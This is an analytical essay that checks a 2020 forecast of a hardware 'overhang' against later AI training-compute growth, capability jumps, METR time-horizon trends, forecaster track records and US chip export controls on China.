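Jones later took "measured in months" to mean at most 18 months. That period ended in January 2022, when the largest published language model had used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Publication dates make developers look slower than they were. DeepMind, which was owned by Google's parent company, trained Gopher in November and December 2020, within five months of Jones's post, and kept it private for a year. Gopher was in GPT-3's class but not much larger.

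The delay was also long for GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, 25 months after the forecast, and released it in March 2023, almost 32 months after it. August is the fairer date because Jones had predicted projects rather than product releases. By then OpenAI had reached two-thirds of the hundredfold increase, seven months later than Jones's most generous deadline.

The two companies Jones named took longer. Google passed 100 times GPT-3's training compute after about 40 months, if the estimate for Gemini Ultra is right. Facebook, by then called Meta, passed it with Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, almost exactly four years after the post.

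Jones was right about the cost. Training GPT-4 took about 243,000 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that it had cost more than $100 million. If compute accounted for $100 million, it cost about $410 per petaflop/s-day, well inside Jones's range. At that price, the hundredfold run in Jones's forecast would have cost about $150 million, a small fraction of the $1 billion that Jones thought a large company might spend.

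Google's machines were also closer to being enough than Jones's figures for Nvidia suggest. DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 TPUs in 920 hours. Running the same machine for a full year would have given about 15 times GPT-3's compute. The 6,144 newer TPUs that trained PaLM could have given about 78 times GPT-3's compute in a year. So by early 2022 Google could have come close to Jones's forecast with two of its existing clusters, though it would have had to dedicate them to the run for a year while better chips and methods appeared.

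Developers have used some of this slack. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, which get more computation from the same chips. But developers can't lengthen their runs indefinitely, and Epoch AI warned that growth could slow after 2027 unless they compensate with more chips.

### Jones's reassessment and Gwern's explanation

Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called the post "shrill", and wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". Jones now thought a hundredfold increase was very unlikely within 18 months, but still saw a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a model ten times larger in that time.

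It isn't clear when the 18 months began. If Jones was counting from the original post, they ended in January 2022, when the factor was 2.7. If he was counting from the reassessment, they ended in October 2022. By then Google had announced PaLM, at 8 times GPT-3's compute, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but not revealed it. The result also depends on whether "larger" refers to compute or parameters. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, exactly ten times as many as GPT-3. But Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for each token, so its parameter count is a poor guide to its compute. The revised forecast was much closer than the first, and none of these outcomes proves it wrong, because Jones claimed only a substantial chance.

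Jones attributed the original mistake to assuming that executives would be as impressed by GPT-3 as Jones was. GPT-3 had made Jones drop everything to work on AI safety, but Jones knew of nobody else who had reacted so strongly. Jones still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the budgets.

Gwern had predicted this difficulty in a comment under the original post, arguing that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. Gwern believed that DeepMind, the other laboratory, expected to build general intelligence by reproducing the brain one module at a time, and so saw no reason to make a single simple network very large. OpenAI, in this account, had less money than either and bet on scale because it could not win by DeepMind's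 methods. Gwern thought competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

In 2021 Gwern added that GPT-3 had used up one overhang, the hardware that an ordinary corporate computer-science budget could buy. The next step needed far more money, although it would still have been cheap compared with developing a drug or building a particle collider. This suggests that Jones's estimate went wrong by counting everything Google could spend, when a research group can use only what its managers will approve. In 2020 they approved enough to train a model like Gopher.

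Other readers offered less flattering explanations for Google's caution. One didn't see what Google would do with GPT-3, and doubted that many people there could approve spending $15 million. Gwern suggested using it to summarise web pages and advertisements for the search engine, where a small improvement could be worth billions. Another reader wondered whether the algorithms of 2020 were like those of 1997, which massive scale would have improved, but not enough to pay for itself. Jones put the chance of this at 30% or more, but argued that a company would be mad to pass up the remaining chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology.

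Google's later actions support Gwern. By 2022 both of its laboratories had moved strongly towards scaling. According to the annotations to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Google's chief executive merged them after ChatGPT's success and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competitor, which became Gemini. Google's largest known training run then grew from 8 to about 160 times the size of GPT-3's within 20 months. Google had been rich throughout, so a change in priorities explains this growth better than a change in means. But Google had also acquired newer chips, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of belief in scaling.

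### How Chinchilla changed the meaning of a larger run

In 2020, "a hundred times larger" could mean 100 times the parameters or 100 times the compute, and people often treated the two as nearly the same. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", by Kaplan and colleagues, encouraged this by recommending that most of any extra compute go to a bigger model and little to more text.

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, which was four times its size and had used a similar amount of compute, and Megatron-Turing NLG, which had used almost 50%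 more compute.

The two rules lead to very different models for the run that Jones predicted.

| A run with 100 times GPT-3's compute | 2020 rule | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5 trillion | 510 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Compute per token when in use, compared with GPT-3 | 29 times | 2.9 times |

PaLM, announced a few days after the Chinchilla paper, had 540 billion parameters, about the right size for a training run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute. But it trained on only 780 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the text such a run would need. Training it on the full amount would have taken about 110 times GPT-3's compute.

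Gwern predicted in 2022 that PaLM would remain the largest model, by parameter count, that uses all its parameters for every token, and that developers would fully train models of about that size. This was close to Jones's forecast but described the resulting model more accurately. Llama 3.1 405B fits the description well, since it is smaller than PaLM and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

People who forecast parameters instead of compute did much worse. In early 2022 one reader of Jones's post reported that engineers who trained large models were confident that models would reach 100 trillion parameters before the end of the decade. Another reader calculated that the trend would reach that number in two to four years. If such a model used all its parameters for each token, the Chinchilla rule implies that it would need about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP to train, over a thousand times as much as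 GPT-6 Astra.

Chinchilla also settled three of Jones's seven worries. Kaplan and colleagues had predicted a breakdown because, under their rule, the amount of text would grow too slowly to support the expected improvement. Training on more text removes that conflict, and GPT-4's training run was about 24 times the predicted limit. Data was a tighter constraint than Jones had calculated, since a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would need about 32 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. But Meta found enough text for a hundredfold run, as Jones had expected. The cost of using the models rose much less than Jones feared. A thousandfold run produces a model only about nine times the size of GPT-3, so the $2 page would cost about two cents.

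A developer in 2022 could get a better model without spending more, which made a larger run less urgent. But a larger run had also become a better investment, because the resulting model would be cheap enough to sell.

### A thousand times GPT-3 and beyond

Jones also speculated about what would follow a thousandfold increase. If the resulting model was obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities, investment would keep rising until the largest models used a substantial share of the world's output. If it was not, progress would "hopefully" slow to the pace of Moore's law.

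xAI passed that mark with Grok 4 in July 2025, five years after the post. Grok 4 was not obviously better than people at most paid work, yet developers kept making their runs larger. OpenAI went to about 2,900 times GPT-3 with GPT-6 Astra. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the thread started by backslashN, guessed that Anthropic would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 4,800 times GPT-3, for a model whose training it has put off until January 2027. Jones had left out the possibility that models well short of human ability would earn enough, or promise enough, to pay for the next run.

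By then, though, the largest run no longer necessarily produced the best model. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 320 times GPT-3's compute. According to backslashN, an Anthropic researcher confirmed that this figure includes training after pretraining.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and, according to Kaplan, teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small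 gaps may mean little. Still, a forecast of pretraining compute alone would have missed much of the progress between these models.

### Comparison with the trend

The idea that companies could afford much larger runs predated 2020. OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez in May 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. It argued that this growth could continue for several years, because companies could buy many more chips or move chips from inference to training. Jones cited the same doubling time and attributed most of the growth to rising investment.

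Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend from GPT-3 gives a hundredfold increase in 23 months, by May 2022. To reach that increase within 18 months of Jones's post, compute would have had to double about every 2.7 months, so Jones's forecast was only a little faster than OpenAI's trend.

But growth had already fallen below the trend by the time Jones wrote. *AI and Compute* reported a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet in 2012 and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, so the compute used in the largest training run had only about doubled in 31 months. At the published rate, it would have grown more than 400-fold.

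A more careful forecaster in July 2020 could have drawn a line from AlexNet straight to GPT-3. That gives a doubling every 4.8 months.

| Basis of the forecast | Time per doubling | Date for 100 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, at the latest | 2.7 months | January 2022 |
| *AI and Compute* | 3.5 months | May 2022 |
| AlexNet to GPT-3 | 4.8 months | January 2023 |

The longer line, from AlexNet to GPT-3, was the most accurate. It puts a run of GPT-4's size in October 2022, two months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. It puts a full hundredfold increase somewhat too early, since no known run reached that size before Gemini Ultra in 2023. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold), doubling about every 5.2 months, which is slightly slower than the line. Even Google's rapid increase from PaLM to Gemini Ultra was only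 about as fast as the line.

Jones's forecast does look better compared with one that extended only the slow growth of 2017 to 2020, since a hundredfold increase would have taken about 17 years at that rate. The cost estimates were a good reason to expect faster growth to return, but not to expect it to exceed the average since 2012, because large companies could have afforded much bigger runs throughout that period too.

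## Which jumps in capability came from hardware that already existed

Checking forecasts one at a time misses any jump that nobody forecast, so we start instead from the best-known advances since 2012. For each one, we ask how far ahead of the trend it was, how many years earlier the hardware could have supported it, and whether anybody had used the idea of an overhang to predict it.

### The case for expecting weaker versions first

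The main rival to overhang forecasts is the view that AI improves without large jumps. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of any invention is easier to build than the invention itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already change the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a testable version of the forecast, which is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. It currently takes about 25 years to double. Christiano still thought there was about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

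AI companies compete to make useful products, so Christiano expected them to make any easy change that would greatly improve a model as soon as they could. If he is right, overhangs should be rare. An overhang would be like a company with excellent products but no sales department. Its sales would rise sharply when it finally hired salespeople, but only because its managers had overlooked something obvious for years.

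AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a lot of it by the time they reach any given level of ability. A jump would then require a new way of using more hardware to suddenly become available.

Yudkowsky replied that progress often looks smooth only afterwards, when somebody has found the right quantity to plot. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin.

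*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on an AI Impacts survey of 38 technological trends. The survey measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. For example, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

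Such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the survey, and 32% of the trends had at least one. But AI Impacts mostly studied trends that someone already suspected had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead started from a list of 50 technologies and estimated that about four, or 8%, would show a jump that large.

Some of the jumps look like overhangs. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that people could have built such a gun for some time but hadn't thought it worthwhile. This explanation resembles Jones's spending claim.

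Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903 but could not fly across the Atlantic until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, so the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped. Intercontinental missiles caused another jump in 1957, and Grace notes that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

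The survey included only two AI trends, chess and image recognition. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

### AlexNet

In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. At that pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, the improvement from 2011 to AlexNet would have taken more than four years instead of one. That pace is based on only two years of results, but Grace also judged AlexNet to be only a few years ahead of the trend.

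Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in five or six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which gamers could buy for about $500 each. Their winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest combined several networks, some trained on extra images. One network alone had an error rate of about 18%, which would still have won easily.

Older cards could have trained AlexNet. Nvidia's 8800 GTX, released in November 2006 for about $600, had a quarter of the memory of a GTX 580 and a little over a fifth of the speed. Eight of them would have had as much memory as the two GTX 580s used for AlexNet. If they had run at about a third of their rated speed, as the GTX 580s did, they would have finished training in a little over six days. Moving data among eight cards would have slowed them down, but even a month would have been practical for a university laboratory.

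So the hardware was ready almost six years early, but for most of that time the obstacle was a lack of labelled images. The first version of ImageNet came out in 2009, and the competition's 1.2 million labelled training images followed in 2010.

Nobody seems to have predicted AlexNet from a hardware overhang. The nearest thing is a 2010 remark by Sandberg, who said that hardware had grown a billionfold without a comparable leap in machine intelligence and thought the missing pieces were insights. AlexNet was a much larger version of a kind of network that researchers had been training since the 1980s, with some recent tricks added. Inadequate hardware had held that method back until about 2006.

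### AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo was one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a jump, and Astral Codex Ten agrees that it "really was a discontinuous improvement" on earlier Go programs.

DeepMind rated the single-machine version of AlphaGo at about 2,890 Elo and Crazy Stone, the best commercial program, at about 1,930. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top professional on equal terms. It took two, so by his estimate AlphaGo was about eight years early. That makes it a stronger candidate for a jump in capability than anything in AI that the AI Impacts survey covered.

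DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 graphics processors over about four weeks. The fastest gaming cards of 2015 were about four times as fast as the GTX 580, so 200 GTX 580s might have been enough. They would have cost about $100,000 in 2011, and the whole system considerably more. The hardware was available about five years before the match. For the first two of those years, few people outside a small group of researchers believed large neural networks were worth training.

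Defenders of the continuity view have two good replies. The first is that AlphaGo had weaker versions. According to DeepMind's later ratings, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 was about 600 Elo points below the one that played Lee. DeepMind kept the Fan Hui match secret until January, so outsiders had only six weeks' warning before the Lee match.

Before DeepMind, hobbyists and small academic groups wrote Go programs, and DeepMind put in far more engineering than any of them. Christiano's argument applies to products that many companies are already trying hard to improve, and before 2014 Go programs weren't among them. This is a fair defense of his argument, but it means the argument can't rule out jumps in neglected areas. The writers who discussed overhangs before 2014 hadn't singled out Go either.

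### GPT-3's few-shot abilities

GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86%, up from a previous best of 68%. It solved every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test and 80% of the three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth of the size, solved only half of the two-digit problems. The error in predicting ordinary text, by contrast, fell smoothly as the models got larger.

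The hardware to train GPT-3 existed at least two years earlier. Summit, a US government supercomputer that opened in June 2018, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 processors. At the speed Jones assumed, they could have trained GPT-3 in less than five days. Titan, Summit's 2012 predecessor, could have done it in about six and a half months at a quarter of its rated speed, but the transformer wasn't invented until 2017.

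This is the best case for the spending claim, because the design and the machines were available but nobody had paid for a run that large. In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* said that companies could afford much more training, but it didn't say what a larger language model would be able to do. Jones wrote about an overhang only after seeing the result.

GPT-3 also fits the continuity view. GPT-2, released in 2019, could already answer questions and summarise text, though badly, without training specific to those tasks. People who had tried it had more than a year's notice of what GPT-3 would do better.

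### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

The new models also worked differently on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of failures by GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon, though it was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4 was.

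Cheap copies soon followed, helped by the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley spent about $30 training small models to check their own work in a number game. A group led from Stanford fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model called s1 on 1,000 worked examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and s1 beat the preview of o1 on competition mathematics.

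That is about seven H100-hours. A V100 is rated at about an eighth of an H100's speed, so 40 V100s, which have the same total memory, could have done the work in about an hour and a half. People could buy suitable V100s in 2018.

But this was only the last stage of training. The Stanford group started from Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens of text. That takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 times GPT-3's compute. The worked examples came from one of Google's reasoning models. So the cheap copies are good evidence that old machines could have taught a capable model to reason, but not that anyone could have built the whole system in 2018.

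A more realistic date is August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with more compute than Qwen2.5-32B needed. This suggests a delay of up to two years, or less if Qwen2.5-32B's better training data was essential.

Leopold Aschenbrenner identified this overhang in June 2024, three months before o1, and called it a "test-time compute overhang". He argued that models could usefully think for only a few hundred tokens, and that a fairly small advance in training might let them use millions. He was right about the cause and the direction. But he had worked at OpenAI until that spring, and the press had been reporting on the company's reasoning research since November 2023, so he wasn't relying on theory alone.

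In a 2021 paper on the board game Hex, Andy Jones found that a player with a tenth of the training compute could perform equally well by using about 15 times as much compute during play. Jones studied a simple game and did not predict when the result would apply to language models, but he identified the trade-off that reasoning models later used.

Reasoning also meets the condition in AI Impacts' argument, since it was a new way to use more hardware. Developers at first used little compute for it and could increase the amount quickly. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train o3 to reason as it had for o1. By July 2025, xAI reported using about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Developers had therefore made most of the easy increases within a year, over several models.

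### A steeper curve or a jump

METR's time horizons are the best record of what happened next. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues used 170 software and research tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours, and timed professionals in more than 800 attempts. For each model they fitted the curve

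p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, p is one half.

Models complete 80% of tasks that are about a fifth of h long, which implies that β is about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks but about 12% of ten-hour tasks.

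GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. Over the six years between them, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. But o3 was significantly above this trend, so Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

In January, METR (2026) repeated the measurements with more long tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold on the original trend.

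This is a large acceleration, but each step was small. The table compares each step with the old seven-month trend, using METR's January estimates.

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | Months since previous model | Months the old trend would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
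| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The biggest step, to o3, gained a little over five months on the old trend. AI Impacts calls a step a discontinuity only if it gains at least ten years.

If progress runs at twice its old pace, it is one year ahead of the old trend after one year and five years ahead after five, even if no single model is that far ahead of its predecessor. METR's figures show such a lead building up. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks in November 2026, about a year before the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reached that level.

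People preparing for AI can notice a change of pace after two or three models and adjust their plans, but a jump gives them no warning.

How long fast growth lasts also helps distinguish an overhang from other causes. Spare hardware can be used up only once, so growth should then return to its old rate. If AI is speeding up AI research, growth can stay fast. Reasoning training was already taking a large share of compute by mid-2025, yet Kinniment and colleagues were still measuring fast growth more than a year later. An overhang can therefore explain the start of the acceleration much better than its persistence.

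METR's findings at Anthropic may explain the later part, but developers were also buying more chips. METR warned that much of the evidence it saw there had several plausible interpretations.

The exact doubling times are less certain than they look. When METR changed its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR thought would take eight hours or more. The starting point and the November result, which alone imply a doubling about every 4.4 months, also come from different tasks.

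The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the historical trends in Grace's survey, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, a new family of superconductors in the 1980s brought a jump and then several years of rapid gains. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, but it suggests that a model somewhat above the trend, as o3 was, can be an early sign of a new growth rate.

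### The mathematics results of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the Navier–Stokes result with a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. The result was a far larger jump relative to expert opinion than AlphaGo was.

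Test scores hardly jumped. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Because scores can't exceed 100%, a fairer measure of progress is the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed.

| Date | Score | Problems solved per problem missed | Average monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | 0.02 | |
| April 2025, o3 as released | 10% | 0.11 | 40% |
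| December 2025 | 40.7% | 0.69 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 94% | 15.7 | 42% |

The odds rose quickly throughout, but not much faster in 2026 than in early 2025. OpenAI had announced a score of about 24% for o3 in December 2024, but with an early version that used a lot of computing power per problem.

The two measures disagree because one counts only results past a threshold, which is also why transatlantic flight looked sudden. Solving an open problem requires finding a proof that every mathematician has missed, so a model slightly below that level solves almost none. Steady improvement can then produce many results suddenly once models reach it. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them.

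OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the unreleased model used, so it is hard to say how much earlier the hardware could have supported this. The company's public GPT-6 Astra used less than twice the training compute of Grok 4, so xAI could probably have trained a model that large in 2025 by running its machines for longer. If the unreleased model was about that size, hardware able to train it had existed for about a year, a much shorter delay than for AlexNet or AlphaGo. The hardware for running the model is just as important, because a single prompt can set off days of computation.

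Few people predicted the results on any grounds. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting them in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of such results by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas.

### Did believers in an overhang forecast better?

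Todd's main finding is that almost everyone underestimated progress in the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI researchers did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

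Todd tried to follow the trend, but his forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, and models passed that within months. He forecast 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early.

He gives two reasons. He was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also assumed that a rise from 2% to 4% implied a later rise from 10% to 12%, when the same growth rate would give 20%.

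Forecasts of METR's time horizons depended heavily on the choice of trend. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 138 minutes when the model was released, so its 80% horizon was probably just under half an hour. Doubling every seven months would raise the 80% horizon to about 2.4 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every 109 days, the rate since 2024 on METR's original tasks, would raise it to about 12 hours. Most forecasters expected 3 hours, close to the slower trend, and models reached that in April. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, near the midpoint of the two trends on a logarithmic scale, looks about right.

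So a forecaster could have done well by extrapolating the recent trend, without the idea of an overhang. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also suggests this. Its forecasters were looking only one year ahead and could start from o3's first FrontierMath score. Their median forecast for that test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They did badly only on a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points.

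Nobody has scored the predictions of overhang believers as a group, so the evidence comes from individuals. Jones expected too much too soon in 2020. Aschenbrenner was right about reasoning in 2024. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* was badly wrong in 2021 about how far existing methods could go.

The scenario AI 2027 is one of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would bring in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

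Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, had written about hardware overhangs in 2020 and worked on the AI Impacts survey. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* covers his review of the forecasts he made in an August 2021 essay. But AI 2027 predicts fast progress mainly because AI systems accelerate research while companies keep adding chips, so its success is better evidence for that acceleration than for a stock of unused hardware.

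The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano led to the most direct comparison. Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

Yudkowsky thought the event twice as likely as the other forecaster did, so the fact that it happened is modest evidence for his view of AI progress. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should now trust his view about twice as much, as far as this one result goes. But both thought the event unlikely, and Yudkowsky gave it a higher probability because he expected AI progress to be uneven, which doesn't require any spare hardware.

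Christiano's larger forecast is still open, since world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one. Todd correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Christiano had also expected AI to transform the economy well before it became extremely powerful. A year in which AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems while most of the economy carried on as usual is a little closer to what Yudkowsky described.

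## Restricting chips: the 2012 argument and the export controls

If spare hardware would make a late breakthrough dangerous, slowing hardware growth should reduce the danger. Writers suggested this more than a decade before any government restricted AI chips. The closest real test began in October 2022, when the United States limited which chips China could buy.

### Proposals to slow hardware

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg listed slowing Moore's law among several protections that society might set up in advance, along with incentives to limit arms races. He doubted that anyone would do it. A breakthrough after decades of disappointing progress would surprise almost everybody, so few people would support maintaining defences against it during those decades, even though slowing Moore's law would be most useful then.

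Gwern's 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law* worked out how a hardware slowdown might be possible. Unlike Sandberg, Gwern wanted to know whether regulation could delay brain emulation, which some people considered more dangerous than AI programmed from scratch. By the estimates in the essay, emulation needs between 10^18 and 10^43 FLOP a second, while good algorithms might let programmed AI run on much less. Slower hardware progress would therefore make programmed AI more likely to come first. Slower software progress would make emulation more likely to come first, and slowing both might only postpone everything.

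The regulatory argument depends on how few companies make chips. Fewer than 14 did most of the world's manufacturing. About 20 could make chips with 130-nanometre features, already old technology in 2012, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres. Gwern attributed this to the cost of a leading factory, which rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. A world body could slow progress by withholding research subsidies, regulating the factories or imposing penalties. If chipmakers responded by moving to many small factories, they would lose their economies of scale and prices would rise anyway.

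Gwern acknowledged that this would do enormous harm, because more expensive processors hurt poor countries and slower economic growth leads to more deaths. Gwern assumed for the sake of argument that someone had made the case for a slowdown, and examined only whether it could work.

Gwern was right about the concentration of chipmaking. By 2022 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing to make the most advanced processors, and all three bought their most important machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The essay's argument about emulation has held up less well. About 1,000 H100 chips can perform 10^18 FLOP a second, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, but nobody can emulate a human brain. If the low estimate is right, emulation now has a large hardware overhang, as Sandberg had feared. Written AI also turned out to need far more hardware than the essay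 implied by contrasting it with emulation, so slower chips would have delayed GPT-3 too.

No government has tried to slow Moore's law itself. In August 2022 the United States approved about $39 billion in subsidies for new chip factories, the opposite of what Gwern described. Two months later it took advantage of the industry's concentration to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

### What Chinese developers could buy

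The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It blocked sales to China of chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also covered the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower links to China, and the Bureau blocked those a year later. The 2023 changes also extended the controls on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

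| Period | Best Nvidia AI chip on legal sale in China | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | About a third of the speed |
| Until October 2023 | H800 | Same speed, but links less than half as fast |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 15% of the speed, with faster memory |
| From July 2025 | H20 again, under licence | As above |
| Mid-2026 to November 2026 | H200, under licence | Same speed, with more and faster memory |

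Since 2023 the main limit has been on "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800, compared with the 2023 limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limit, with a score of about 2,400. The H20 is slow for training, but its fast memory makes it useful for running models.

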